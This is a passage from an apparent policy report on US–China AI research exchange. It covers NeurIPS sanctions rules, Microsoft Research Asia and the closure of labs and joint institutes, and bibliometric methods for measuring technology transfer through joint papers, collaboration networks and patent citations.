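The IEEE had somewhat more reason to worry than NeurIPS, because Huawei's reviewers would have received other people's unpublished manuscripts, whereas NeurIPS was refusing manuscripts from companies like Huawei. But the IEEE manuscripts were meant for publication, and the Commerce Department settled the matter by clarifying that peer review was not a controlled service under the EAR.

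NeurIPS had no such ruling from OFAC when it corrected its policy. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* argues that this makes the 2026 correction more fragile, because it depends on the foundation's own judgement of what the law requires. That argument is fair, although NeurIPS describes the policy as consistent with its own past practice and the IEEE's. Yasser Roudi, a professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the handbook could have specified whether the organisers had asked OFAC for exemptions. If an organiser did ask and published OFAC's answer, other conferences would not have to guess.

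### How much conferences depend on Chinese researchers

A boycott could have done real damage. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of the think tank Carnegie China traced the careers of more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025. They found that 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). In 2022 the United States led by 46% to 27%. The career data are self-reported and cover fewer than half of the conference's authors, so the exact gap is uncertain, but differences in who reported are unlikely to explain a change this large.

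Counts of papers are less consistent. The Wire China cites an analysis in which China overtook the United States at NeurIPS in 2025. But *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* credits mainland institutions with only 12 to 15% of accepted papers, and doesn't show how it got that figure. The Association for Computing Machinery, another American publisher, told The Wire China that 40% of its 40,000 articles in 2025 had a corresponding author in China, double the share in 2020.

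In 2025, NeurIPS had over 20,000 reviewers and more than 1,600 area chairs to oversee them. The conference doesn't publish their nationalities. If a fifth of the reviewers had withdrawn, the rest would each have had a quarter more papers to read, because organisers could hardly have replaced 4,000 specialists within weeks.

It is harder to say how many Chinese researchers stayed away. CAST kept its penalties after the apology, and a Chinese scientist told The Wire China in April that many of his peers had decided not to submit because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" at home. But official disapproval may not be such an effective deterrent. The CCF had downgraded IJCAI, a long-established general AI conference, from its top category to the second, yet Chinese researchers still submitted more than 4,000 papers to the 2026 meeting, over 60% of the total, according to Leiphone's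 *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. However, a lower rating is a much milder signal than a boycott, and IJCAI had not caused offence.

### Visas and the host country

Many IJCAI 2026 authors never reached the meeting in Bremen, Germany. China had the most registrations, 669 against Germany's 667, but Leiphone's reporter saw far fewer Chinese researchers in the halls. An Bo, one of the programme's organisers, blamed strict visa officers at the German consulate in Guangzhou, who had refused many applicants. The organisers didn't publish attendance by country, so this account rests on two people's impressions.

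American visas are a familiar obstacle to attending conferences. Roudi, who was born in Iran, has never attended NeurIPS, partly because of the time it takes to apply for a visa. Some Chinese researchers who live in the United States avoid conferences abroad because they fear that officials won't let them back in. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) also reports this fear.

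Holding a conference in several countries helps researchers who have trouble travelling to one of them. NeurIPS 2026 is due to open in Sydney on 6 December, with smaller meetings in Atlanta and Paris from 9 December and a virtual option. A Chinese student in California can go to Atlanta without leaving the United States, while a colleague in Beijing can apply for an Australian or French visa. NeurIPS (2026) advised applicants for financial help to consider travel authorisation before choosing a city, because they can't transfer an award to another city.

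The split also means that researchers at different sites may never meet. Of the 102 workshops that NeurIPS (2026) announced, 48 are in Sydney, 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta. Workshops are small meetings on a single subject, where people often present unfinished work. Someone who can enter only one of the three countries misses at least half of them in person. Recordings can replace the talks, but that person would still miss the conversations afterwards.

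Some critics of the March handbook wanted the NeurIPS Foundation itself to leave the United States. Unlike a change of venue, this would take the foundation out of OFAC's direct jurisdiction, but American reviewers and sponsors would still have to obey the SDN rules.

### Work that companies do not present

Conferences also cover less of the leading work than they used to, because companies keep more of it secret. Most of the notable models in Stanford HAI's count for 2025 came without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now withhold basic details of several of their largest models. A researcher who attends NeurIPS may not learn how those models were built. Some companies still publish useful detail, though sometimes late, as DeepSeek did with R1's training settings.

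Data on where NeurIPS authors work supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Google was the top workplace in Carnegie China's 2022 ranking, and by 2025 Peking University, Tsinghua University and South Korea's KAIST held the top three places. Google may be publishing less, or the universities may have grown. Paper counts also can't show whether a company is withholding research, since it can publish as many papers as before and leave out the methods behind its best model.

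### Whether excluding listed bodies achieves anything

Refusing a company's papers does little to stop it from learning. Huawei's engineers can read the NeurIPS proceedings even if they can't submit papers. The March rule would mainly have kept Huawei's results from everyone else. Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Wire China that work from DeepSeek and Alibaba had changed practices across the industry, so losing Huawei's results could matter.

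Supporters of exclusion can reply that a conference gives authors more than an audience. Reviewers provide free expert criticism, an accepted paper makes a laboratory more attractive to recruits, and presenters meet possible collaborators. CAST's penalties are good evidence that acceptance brings standing that matters for careers and grants, since withdrawing recognition would otherwise have little effect. But a listed company gains AI capability from that standing only if it helps the company hire people or win partners it couldn't have found another way, and a company as well known as Huawei probably needs little help.

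Organisers have to follow the law on SDNs whatever they think of this argument, but refusing papers from other listed bodies seems to do more harm than good. Organisers worried about recruitment can instead decline a company's sponsorship or its exhibition stand. Huawei has sponsored NeurIPS, according to Reuters, and refusing its money would limit its access to students without stopping anyone from reading its papers.

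## Keeping or closing a research lab or joint institute in China

Researchers can learn from each other for a few days at a conference, but for years at a foreign company's laboratory in Beijing. The company or university that runs a lab or joint institute can limit its work, move its staff abroad or close it. Microsoft Research Asia, which opened in Beijing in 1998, has the longest record for judging these choices.

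### How the Beijing laboratory trained people

Training was part of the plan from the start. When Microsoft (1998) announced the laboratory, China's information industry minister, Wu Jichuan, said research centres of this kind would speed up the country's computing industry and help develop scientific talent. The laboratory began with a dozen employees. Ten years later it had 350 employees and as many interns, according to Microsoft (2008).

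Microsoft Research Asia trained interns and ran joint doctoral programmes, in which students enrolled at a Chinese university but did much of their research at Microsoft. It also funded young scholars and helped universities design courses, as Microsoft Research's *Growing a generation of computer scientists* describes. It supported more than 70 research projects at Peking University alone, involving over 80 teachers and 200 students, according to Pandaily's *Microsoft Research Asia Refutes Rumors of Relocating from China to Canada* (2023).

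Much of what these people learned was tacit. Baining Guo, who joined the laboratory in its early days, recalled that colleagues tried to find flaws in each other's ideas, and a researcher might see two ideas fail before finding out what was really going on.

The laboratory still takes visiting faculty. Its 2026 programme brings in university teachers for three months of full-time work, and is limited to those who finished their doctorates within the past seven years. They join Microsoft's internal projects and get computing power, tools and data, according to Microsoft Research. With special approval, they can work remotely for up to a month. The programme is open to scholars from any country, so some of them bring know-how to Beijing rather than taking it away.

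### Where the alumni went

By 2018 the laboratory had published more than 5,000 papers and had about 7,000 alumni. Its alumni association includes interns and visiting scholars as well as employees. Because interns stay for less time than staff, most of the 7,000 were probably students who spent some months there rather than experienced researchers.

Wang (2016), writing in a Chinese magazine, counted more than 500 former members in China's big information technology companies. This is a small part of the total, though the count leaves out start-ups and universities. Guo has repeated a claim that over half of China's technology leaders came from the laboratory, but he attributed it only to what "some say".

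The laboratory's influence is easier to see in its alumni. The table combines posts listed by the alumni association and Wang with names from the newsletter The Abacus.

| Former member | Later posts |
|---|---|
| Kai-Fu Lee, the laboratory's first head | Google; now runs the investment firm Sinovation Ventures |
| Zhang Yaqin | President of the search company Baidu; now heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research |
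| Zhang Hongjiang | Chief executive of the software company Kingsoft; now chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence |
| Harry Shum | Now chairs a digital economy research institute in Shenzhen |
| Wang Jian | Created Alibaba's cloud business |
| Tang Xiao'ou | Founded SenseTime, a computer vision company |
| Lin Bin | Co-founded the electronics company Xiaomi |

The Abacus also lists ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, and so does *Microsoft Aided an Adversary's AI Ambitions*, a case against the laboratory by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation. Neither shows that he worked in the laboratory rather than elsewhere in Microsoft, so he is not a reliable example.

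Nearly half of the students at Chinese universities who won the laboratory's doctoral fellowships in 2009 and 2010 later worked overseas, according to MacroPolo's *The Talent*. The fellows were unusually strong and had good offers from abroad, so the share among all alumni may have been lower.

### ResNet

The laboratory's best-known result shows how much knowledge also flowed out of China. In 2015 four of its researchers, Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun, found a way to train much deeper neural networks. At the time, adding layers to an already deep network often made it worse, even on the pictures it had trained on. The team added a shortcut that carries each block's input past the block and adds it to the output,

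$$y = x + F(x)$$

where $x$ is the input and $F(x)$ is the change that the block learns to make. A block with nothing useful to add can set $F(x)$ close to zero and pass its input on, so extra layers do much less harm.

The winning model in the main image recognition contest had 22 layers in 2014 and 152 in 2015, according to TWIML AI's *On AI in China, with Microsoft Research's Peter Lee*. The 2015 winner, ResNet, came from a laboratory in Beijing and used shortcuts around its layers. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, has the same kind of shortcut, so every major American AI company uses an idea from that laboratory.

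Matt Sheehan's *Who Benefits From American AI Research in China?* (MacroPolo, 2019) traces who gained from ResNet, an image-recognition method developed at Microsoft's research lab in Beijing. Microsoft had a short head start at most, because the team put the paper online right after the 2015 ImageNet contest and competitors quickly adopted the method. Sheehan thinks Microsoft gained more from the lab's reputation, which helped it recruit.

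The ResNet paper had four authors at Microsoft Research Asia, and all of them had left the lab by 2019. Kaiming He went to Facebook in California. Xiangyu Zhang and Jian Sun joined Megvii, a Chinese facial recognition company that the US government later put on the Entity List over surveillance in Xinjiang. Shaoqing Ren co-founded Momenta, a self-driving company in Beijing. All four had trained at universities in mainland China or Hong Kong, and none appears to have lived or worked outside China before the paper. The paper was public, so Megvii could have used ResNet without hiring anyone, but hiring Zhang and Sun gave it people who might find the next such method.

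Peter Lee, who leads Microsoft Research, thinks ResNet went so much against accepted wisdom that a more established American or European laboratory might never have pursued it. Lee has an interest in defending the Beijing laboratory, and his claim cannot be tested.

Sheehan also considers what would have happened if Washington had forced Microsoft to close the laboratory in 2012. Kaiming He and Jian Sun had worked together for three years by then. They might have moved to Microsoft's headquarters and published ResNet there, and Sun might have stayed with American companies. They might equally have joined Baidu, which opened a deep learning institute in 2013, and would probably still have published. If they had gone to a military laboratory, the rest of the world might have had to wait for someone else to find the method. MacroPolo is more confident that China's AI industry would have developed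 much later if the laboratory had not opened in 1998, when China had few other places to learn this work.

### The limits Microsoft set

By 2023 the laboratory had become a political problem for Microsoft. US officials had asked whether keeping a 200-person laboratory in China was tenable, according to the New York Times article *Microsoft Debates What to Do With A.I. Lab in China* (Weise, Metz and McCabe, 2024). People who knew of the discussions said the risks were that China might hack or infiltrate the laboratory, or that its researchers might leave for companies close to the government. Senator Josh Hawley called for Microsoft to "shut it down," according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Beijing AI Lab Faces Mounting Pressure Amid US-China Tech War*.

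Microsoft considered closing the laboratory but kept it open with restrictions. It limited work on quantum computing, facial recognition and synthetic media, such as faked video. It kept researchers in China off the small teams that had early access to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. It also said it would not hire or work with students and researchers from universities affiliated with the Chinese military. This last rule addressed an earlier criticism, as the Financial Times had reported in April 2019 that researchers at the laboratory had written three AI papers with people from the military's National University of Defense Technology.

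These limits protect the parent company's newest work, but they make the laboratory less attractive to ambitious researchers. Those who want to train large models can now do so at a Chinese company, with fewer restrictions and without leaving home. The Standard's *Microsoft retreats in China but AI boom helps it keep a window open*, a Reuters story from August 2026, says American export controls on chips and models have restricted Microsoft's engineers in China and made them harder to keep.

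China provides only about 1.5% of Microsoft's revenue, and in 2023 some executives wanted to leave the market altogether. Microsoft stayed because it had found a profitable business serving Chinese companies abroad, such as ByteDance, and believed it needed a presence in China to reach the country's engineers. Its technology leaders also argued that the laboratory had produced important breakthroughs.

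### Vancouver and the other sites

In June 2023 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory was applying for visas to move top AI researchers from Beijing to Vancouver. Its sources said the move could affect 20 to 40 people, and some researchers called it the "Vancouver Plan". According to Business 2 Community, Microsoft said the number was wrong and no such plan existed. TechNode reported that the company did confirm it was setting up a Vancouver laboratory aligned with the Beijing one, with staff from several of its laboratories, including those in China.

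The two accounts differ mainly on numbers and purpose. Weise and colleagues later reported that some researchers would move from China, and that Vancouver was also a backup in case more had to leave. Researchers in Vancouver could freely use computing power and OpenAI systems that were off limits in Beijing. In March 2026, Microsoft Research's page for the Vancouver laboratory listed 11 researchers. That is fewer people than the reported transfer involved, but the list may be incomplete, and some who moved may have changed jobs since.

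The laboratory has since spread further, and in May 2026 Microsoft Research listed its staff in Beijing, Shanghai, Hong Kong, Tokyo, Singapore and Vancouver, still under one managing director. The Singapore laboratory had been open for a year by September, according to Microsoft Research's *Singapore lab builds connections, drives frontier research in year one* (2026). The Vancouver staff work on using language models to design and run AI computing systems. The laboratory as a whole studies the foundations of computing, systems that combine text, images and sound, and AI for science, industry and society.

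This spread lets Microsoft keep its Chinese researchers while doing sensitive work elsewhere, but it also makes technology transfer harder to track. A project may have a leader in Vancouver and programmers in Beijing, so the parent company has to control access to files across borders every day, much as a university does with a visiting researcher.

### Other corporate laboratories

Several other Western laboratories in China have shrunk or closed, though the companies rarely give security as the reason. IBM shut its Chinese research and development division in early 2025 after 32 years, saying that its mission was complete and that it was moving towards global integration. The market research firm TrendForce, which cites Chinese media for this account, adds that IBM reportedly cut about 1,600 research jobs in China the year before.

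Amazon closed its Shanghai AI laboratory in July 2025, seven years after opening it. A scientist there wrote that the company was dissolving the team because of strategic adjustments amid tensions between the United States and China. Amazon said only that it had made a difficult business decision to cut some jobs. Google announced an AI centre in Beijing in December 2017 and has since cut back its presence in China too.

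Microsoft also closed a laboratory in Shanghai in January or February 2025. It had opened in May 2019 to help companies use AI and connected devices, according to tech360.tv's *Microsoft Closes Shanghai AI Lab Amid Broader China Retreat*. It was separate from Microsoft Research Asia, though headlines about Microsoft closing its "AI lab" in China can suggest otherwise. Reuters, in *Microsoft venture Wicresoft to halt China operations, lay off staff, report says*, carried by Fidelity, describes the closure as part of a wider retreat caused by political tension and strong Chinese competitors.

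The retreat continued in 2026, when Microsoft reportedly cut 200 to 400 Azure cloud jobs in China. Some staff could move to Canada, while AI teams in Shanghai and Suzhou kept their jobs, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts Hundreds of Azure Jobs in China*.

These cases are a poor guide to what security rules alone would do. Some of the laboratories would probably have closed anyway, because sales were falling, local rivals were improving and engineers in China were no longer cheap.

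### University joint institutes

A foreign university has less control over a joint institute than Microsoft has over its own laboratory. Chinese regulations in force since 2003 require Chinese members to hold at least half the seats on a joint institution's governing board. Some institutes are separate legal bodies, such as Duke Kunshan University, which Duke runs with Wuhan University. Others are part of the Chinese university. The engineering institute that the University of Michigan ran with Shanghai Jiao Tong University was one of these.

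The partners' agreement decides who owns the results. Unless it provides otherwise, a Chinese university that employs the researchers will usually own what they invent, because under Chinese patent law an invention made as part of an employee's job normally belongs to the employer. A visiting American professor is normally still bound by the home university's policy. Papers are simpler because everyone can read them, whoever owns the rights.

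Students often travel between the United States and China more than professors do. At the Michigan institute, undergraduates could spend two years in Shanghai and two in Ann Arbor and earn a degree from each university. Many such students stay in the United States for a doctorate, so an institute can bring talent to the American side as well as train it for China. American professors usually go to China to teach for only a few weeks or a term, so they pass on less about current projects than a colleague who stays for years, unless they also supervise research students there.

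### The House committees' reports

In September 2024 the House Select Committee and the House education committee published *CCP on the Quad*, which argued that hundreds of millions of dollars in federal research money had helped China advance in AI, robotics, nuclear technology and quantum computing. It also singled out joint institutes as a way for American expertise to reach Chinese universities with military ties.

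A second report, *Joint Institutes, Divided Loyalties*, followed in September 2025. The committees identified more than a hundred further partnerships they considered risky and examined over fifty of them in depth, according to the House Select Committee on China's *In New Report, Moolenaar and Walberg Identify More University Partnerships* (2025). They object that joint institutes operate under Chinese law, have Chinese-majority boards and a Party presence in their leadership, and depend on Chinese government money that must serve national goals.

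Those features are real, but most follow from Chinese law and would also apply to a joint degree in accounting. They show that the American university has limited control, but reveal little about what it passes on. The committees' specific examples are more useful. They include three joint degrees with the defence-linked universities known as the Seven Sons; a University of Houston partnership with Dalian Maritime University on submarine engineering; and a dual degree in aircraft engines that Southern Illinois University Carbondale ran with Shenyang Aerospace University, which a state-owned maker of fighter aircraft helps supervise.

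None of those examples is mainly about AI. An undergraduate dual degree also differs a good deal from a research laboratory, since much of the material it teaches is in textbooks. The objection to teaching aircraft engine design at a university tied to a fighter manufacturer is that graduates are likely to work for that manufacturer. The same objection might apply to an AI course if a defence company hires most of the class, but the committees' press release gives no figures on where graduates went.

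The universities disputed much of the first report. Georgia Tech said that its Shenzhen institute, which it ran with Tianjin University, had done no research and transferred no technology. Berkeley, which had an institute in Shenzhen with Tsinghua University, said its researchers openly published the results of all their work. The Associated Press reported that Berkeley nevertheless decided to leave the institute, partly because it could not see what researchers from the other institutions were doing there.

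| American university | Chinese partner | The partner's defence ties | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia Tech | Tianjin University | On the Entity List since December 2020 | Announced in September 2024 that it would leave |
| Berkeley | Tsinghua University | ASPI's tracker rates it very high risk | Was giving up its ownership by September 2024 |
| Michigan | Shanghai Jiao Tong University | A laboratory that contributed to a hypersonic missile project | Announced in January 2025 that it would leave |
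| Duke | Wuhan University | At least one defence laboratory | Kept the joint university despite pressure from the committees in 2025 |

Georgia Tech gave the clearest reason for leaving, which was that Tianjin University's continued presence on the Entity List made the partnership untenable. If its account of the institute is right, leaving ended a teaching programme and little else. Berkeley's reason, that it couldn't see what went on in its institute, is more worrying and applies more widely, because a university needs that knowledge to judge and answer for what an institute that bears its name transfers.

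The University of Michigan left its joint institute after John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, urged it to in an October 2024 letter. By October 2025, his committee was publishing a list of universities that had ended partnerships. Moolenaar had hoped the SAFE Research Act would end the remaining joint institutes, but it did not become law.

### Where people go when a laboratory closes

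Closing a laboratory stops only part of the transfer, contrary to what advocates of closure assume. The laboratory's equipment, access to the parent's files and training of newcomers are lost or pass to someone else, but its staff remain and already have the tacit knowledge.

The best evidence comes from 2024, when Microsoft offered to move engineers from China to the United States and other Western countries. It made 1,000 offers, and only about a third were accepted, according to a Reuters story in The Standard. Many senior engineers instead left for Chinese universities and technology companies, where they could do top-level research and stay near their families. The figures come from two people familiar with the matter, and Microsoft confirmed only that it had made offers. Earlier reports put the number at 700 to 800, mostly people working on cloud computing and machine learning, according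 to Semafor's *Microsoft’s offer to relocate China workers could hit Beijing’s AI ambitions*.

The offer was not part of a closure. People who refused could keep their jobs, according to one source in the South China Morning Post, and the offer extended well beyond the research laboratory. Staff about to lose their jobs might accept more often. But the offer was generous and came from an employer they knew, so it seems unlikely that a closure would lead nearly everyone to leave China.

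A rough calculation shows how closing changes the timing. A laboratory that stays open loses a share $a$ of its staff each year. If it closes, everyone leaves except the share $m$ who accept a transfer abroad. Ordinary departures catch up with the closure after

$$t = \frac{1-m}{a}$$

years, if the owner replaces those who leave. Microsoft's attrition in China was about 17% in the mid-2010s and later fell below 10%. With a third accepting a transfer, $t$ is about four years at the higher rate and nearly seven at 10%. For a laboratory of 200 people, a closure would put about 133 researchers on the local market at once, compared with 20 to 34 a year if it stayed open.

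The calculation leaves out the interns whom an open laboratory trains, who may be as numerous as its staff. Counting them would make the total transfer from keeping the laboratory open catch up sooner with the total from closing it. But the calculation also ignores that a student whom Microsoft turns away in 2026 can go to DeepSeek, ByteDance or Tsinghua and may learn just as much, which was not true in 1998. It also assumes that the same share of leavers would join Chinese employers whether the laboratory closes or stays open. On balance, closing the laboratory now would probably speed up transfer for a few years and reduce it only slightly afterwards.

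Three of the four ResNet authors moved to Chinese companies while the laboratory was open and at its most successful, so keeping a laboratory open doesn't stop its researchers from leaving either. IBM's closure would be a better test than Microsoft's offer, because everyone there lost their job. A study could track IBM's roughly 1,600 former research staff through their later papers, patents and employers.

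When a foreign university leaves a joint institute, even more stays in China than when a research lab closes, because most of the teachers remain along with the equipment. Michigan's departure ends visits by its professors and students' regular route to Ann Arbor. That affects what future students learn, but not what earlier students already know.

### Choosing between them

An owner deciding whether to keep or close a laboratory has to compare what it gains from the laboratory with what it gives away, and both depend on how the laboratory is run.

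| | Keep it, with limits | Move staff abroad | Close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent gained | Can still recruit in China, though the limits put some people off | Keeps those who agree to move | Loses most of the staff and the route to new ones |
| Know-how given | Staff and interns take home what they learned on permitted topics | Those who refuse may join local employers | Many leave at once, then nothing new |
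| Control over topics | Strong for a company, weak for a joint institute | Strong | None over what former staff do next |

An American company can't be expected to get this balance right for everyone, because it allows for the competition it will face itself but has less reason to care about losses to other American firms or about military use. *The Dynamics of Technology Transfer* (Choi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) finds that American companies form joint ventures in China for cheaper labour and market access, and that the knowledge they pass on strengthens their later Chinese competitors. *How do Multinationals Impact China's Technology?* (Ma and Zhan, 2024) also finds, in patent data, that foreign companies' technologies later reach Chinese firms. Neither study is about AI, where so much is public anyway, but a company's interests differ from its government's in the same way.

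That gap gives governments a reason to ask questions, as the Biden administration did of Microsoft, but not necessarily to order closures. In a review of research on multinationals, Alfaro, Chen and Javorcik conclude that companies respond to controls on knowledge by moving research and reorganising, so the net effect of the controls is uncertain. Microsoft's new laboratories in Vancouver and Singapore look like such a response. They kept some researchers from joining Chinese companies, which a closure alone would not have done.

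The critics' strongest argument concerns the laboratory's long-term effects. The Foundation for American Innovation calls it a finishing school for China's technology elite and argues that the knowledge it transferred strengthened China's army and its surveillance of citizens. The careers in the table support the first claim, and the fact that two ResNet authors moved to Megvii supports the claim about surveillance. The three papers written with a military university show contact with the army, but not that the army gained anything it couldn't have read in published work. This evidence is a better argument against opening such a laboratory in 1998 than for closing it today, because most of those researchers left long ago.

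For a company, keeping the laboratory with firm limits therefore seems the better choice in most cases, provided the limits work. If the Beijing staff can't do their jobs without the parent's unreleased weights or newest training methods, the company should move that work out, and close the laboratory if nothing worthwhile remains. It should also offer to move the people whose knowledge it most wants to keep before it announces any restrictions, because people who have just lost access to the best projects are the most likely to be talking to a rival.

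A university should be quicker to leave a joint institute than to close a lab of its own, because it usually can't set the institute's research topics alone. It should leave if the partner won't let it see the research, or if the institute shares staff or equipment with a defence laboratory. An institute that only teaches can be worth keeping even with an imperfect partner, provided the subject isn't close to the partner's military work. For example, a dual degree in mechanical engineering like Michigan's is easier to defend with a civilian university than with one that trains missile designers.

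Departures from a lab in China sometimes benefit the United States. On 30 November 2026, Liu Jing, a senior researcher at Microsoft Research Asia, announced a move to the University of Utah (张, 2026, *FAST 最佳论文得主、微软亚研刘璟，将入职犹他大学，正招募 PhD 和 RA*). Liu, who won a best paper award at the data storage conference FAST, works on computing systems for AI agents and is already recruiting doctoral students.

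## Estimating transfer from papers, citations and patents

The case for restricting a collaboration is stronger the more AI capability it transfers, but nobody can measure that transfer directly. Researchers usually estimate it from the public record of joint papers, citations and patents. These records provide plenty to count, but an estimate also needs evidence of which side gained and a counterfactual, meaning what the receiving side would have learned without the collaboration. Publication records are weak evidence of which side gained and rarely provide a counterfactual.

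### Counting joint papers

Under full counting, every paper with at least one author in each country counts as one joint paper, whether it has two authors or a hundred. Fractional counting gives a paper less weight when the link between the two countries is a smaller part of the team's work. One version takes the share of all author pairs that connect the two countries,

$$c = \frac{n_A\, n_B}{n(n-1)/2}$$

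where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of authors in each country and $n$ is the total. A paper by one American and one Chinese author has a single pair, so $c$ is 1. If three Germans join them, there are ten pairs, only one of which connects the United States and China, and $c$ falls to 0.1. Full counting would treat the two papers as equal.

Two measures of international collaboration can show opposite trends in the same papers. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, examined 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2024. In computer vision, the share of papers with authors in more than one country kept rising and reached 40% in the last five years. But the share of author pairs that crossed a border rose and then fell. Teams grew over the period, so presumably more papers had one or two foreign authors in a large,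 mostly domestic team.

A raw count also rises whenever both countries publish more. Suppose each country writes 10,000 papers a year, 500 of them together. If both double their output and researchers choose partners as before, joint papers double to 1,000, although nobody has become keener on working abroad. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* corrects for this with a measure it calls collaboration intensity,

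$$I = \frac{C}{\sqrt{R_A R_B}}$$

where $C$ is the weighted number of joint papers and $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two countries' total outputs. In the example, leaving the weights aside, the intensity is 5% both before and after the doubling.

Measuring joint papers as a share of only one country's output can mislead, because China's output has grown much faster than its partners'. China's share of the world's AI publications rose from 4.9% in 2000 to 35.9% in 2025, while the American share fell from 27.6% to 12.0%, according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025). In *AI entanglements*, MERICS found nearly 37,000 joint European-Chinese AI papers from 2017 to 2022. Their share of European output doubled over those years, but their share of China's English-language output grew more slowly.

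### Joint work compared with a random network

In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) account for every country's growth at once. They took 1,992,760 AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 from OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work. For each year, they built two networks of countries, one based on the number of papers researchers from each pair of countries wrote together and the other based on citations.

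Their own example shows why the raw counts need adjusting. In 2021 France was a partner in 52 of Tunisia's 352 international papers (15%) and 198 of Italy's 3,630 (5%). Italy wrote almost four times as many papers with France as Tunisia did, but about ten times as many international papers overall. If French researchers had picked partners in proportion to those totals, Italy's lead would have been much larger, so Tunisia's tie to France is closer than the raw count suggests.

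To make this comparison for every pair, Gallo and colleagues generated 500 random networks for each year. These keep each country's total of joint papers and its number of partner countries the same on average, but otherwise leave it to chance who works with whom. The score for a pair of countries is

$$z = \frac{w - E[w]}{\sigma[w]}$$

where $w$ is the real number of joint papers, $E[w]$ is the average in the random networks and $\sigma[w]$ is their spread. A score above 2 counts as a significant tie, and a negative score means that the two countries work together less than chance would predict.

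By this measure, the United States and China grew apart between 2000 and 2021 in both citations and joint papers. Both counts rose steadily, but more slowly than expected from the random networks. Since 2008, no other pair of countries has written more AI papers together.

This drift began in the 2000s, so security policy can't explain all of it. The China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme against economic espionage that also prosecuted academics, started only in 2018 and ended in 2022. A random network shows roughly what would happen if countries chose partners by size alone, ignoring language, distance and money, but a policymaker needs to know what would have happened without a particular visa rule. The value of $z$ shows how unusual a gap is, not how many papers are missing.

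From 2017 to 2021 the United States had significant ties with 46 countries, and China with only 17, mostly neighbours and old partners such as Vietnam and Pakistan. The trend was more favourable to China than these totals. Among the 30 countries that publish most on AI, Britain and Germany moved towards the United States and away from China, while India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan did the reverse. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both.

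These are changes in collaboration rather than levels of it, and India still worked with the United States significantly more than chance would predict. Some groupings also depend on details of the method. Australia moved towards China alone in one version of the analysis and towards both China and the United States in another.

Even if direct US–China collaboration is restricted, a method can still pass between the two through countries with growing ties to both. For example, a method developed in Boston can reach Beijing through collaborators in Paris. The collaboration network shows that such a route exists, but it can't confirm that anyone used it.

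### What AI patents cite

Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, trained a language model to recognise AI patents. They found about 877,000 among US patents granted from 1976 to 2023, and 652,000 among Chinese patents granted from 2010 to 2023. In a test on US patents labelled by hand, 97% of the patents the model identified as AI were about AI, and it found 91% of all the AI patents. For Chinese patents they relied on indirect checks, such as whether the wording resembled that of US AI patents.

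They then measured how strongly Chinese patents draw on American ones,

$$p = \frac{n_{CU}/x_U}{n_{CC}/x_C}$$

where $n_{CU}$ and $n_{CC}$ are the citations that Chinese patents make to American and to Chinese patents in a given year, and $x_U$ and $x_C$ are the numbers of earlier patents available to cite. Suppose Chinese AI patents make 300 citations to a stock of 1 million American patents and 900 to a stock of 1.5 million Chinese ones. Then $p$ is 0.5, which means that inventors cite a typical American patent half as often as a typical Chinese one.

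Since about 2005 this index has risen in both directions, for AI and for other technologies. Chinese AI patents cite American patents more intensively than other Chinese patents do, while American AI patents cite Chinese ones less intensively than other American patents do. The imbalance is greatest in fields that depend on algorithms and data, and smaller in hardware. Fang and colleagues conclude that AI shows little sign of decoupling and that Chinese inventors still rely heavily on recent American work. An earlier study of many technologies by Han, Jiang and Mei found that ties strengthened in the early 2000s and later weakened.

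The index can overstate China's reliance on American work when the stock of Chinese patents grows. If the Chinese stock in the example grew to 3 million because of patents that nobody cites, $p$ would double to 1 without any extra citations to American work. China granted about 895,000 patents in 2023, against 227,000 in the United States, so some of the rise in Chinese reliance may come from growth in uncited patents. The same growth should lower the index of American reliance on Chinese patents, yet that index rose too. The evidence that American inventors increasingly use Chinese patents is therefore the stronger half of the finding. The index also counts citations to earlier patents of any age, so it can't show on its own that the American work was recent.

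The patents also help to show how far knowledge spreads after it reaches a partner university. Fang and colleagues adjusted citations for the number of patents each kind of organisation holds. For AI patents, companies received about 10% of the adjusted citations from American research institutions and about 40% of those from Chinese ones. The Chinese figure combines private and state-owned companies, which inflates it somewhat, but not enough to explain the difference. This difference supports the claim of the student in the Stanford Review that Chinese universities and companies work more closely together than American ones.

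### How both findings can hold

The papers that Gallo and colleagues studied end in 2021, while the patents run to 2023. Companies produce a larger share of the patents than of the papers, and a patent granted in 2023 usually reflects work done some years earlier. But the choice of baseline probably matters most. Gallo and colleagues compare the US–China link with both countries' links to the rest of the world, while Fang and colleagues compare China's use of American patents with its use of its own. The numbers in this table are invented, and the amount of work available to cite is held constant.

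| Citations by Chinese inventors | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| To Chinese work | 100 | 100 |
| To American work | 50 | 80 |
| To work from other countries | 50 | 160 |

American work has become more important relative to Chinese work, with the ratio rising from 0.5 to 0.8, but less important relative to other foreign work, with its share of foreign citations falling from a half to a third. Officials need the first comparison to judge whether China still learns from American inventions, and the second to judge whether it has other places to learn from.

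### The fall after 2019

ASPI's data, which run to 2024, show that weighted collaboration between the United States and China peaked in 2019 and has since fallen. The data cover more than 7 million papers on 74 technologies that ASPI considers critical, not only AI. American scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 and now take part in slightly more than a quarter, though the United States remains China's largest partner. Adjusted for output, collaboration is drifting back towards its 2005 level.

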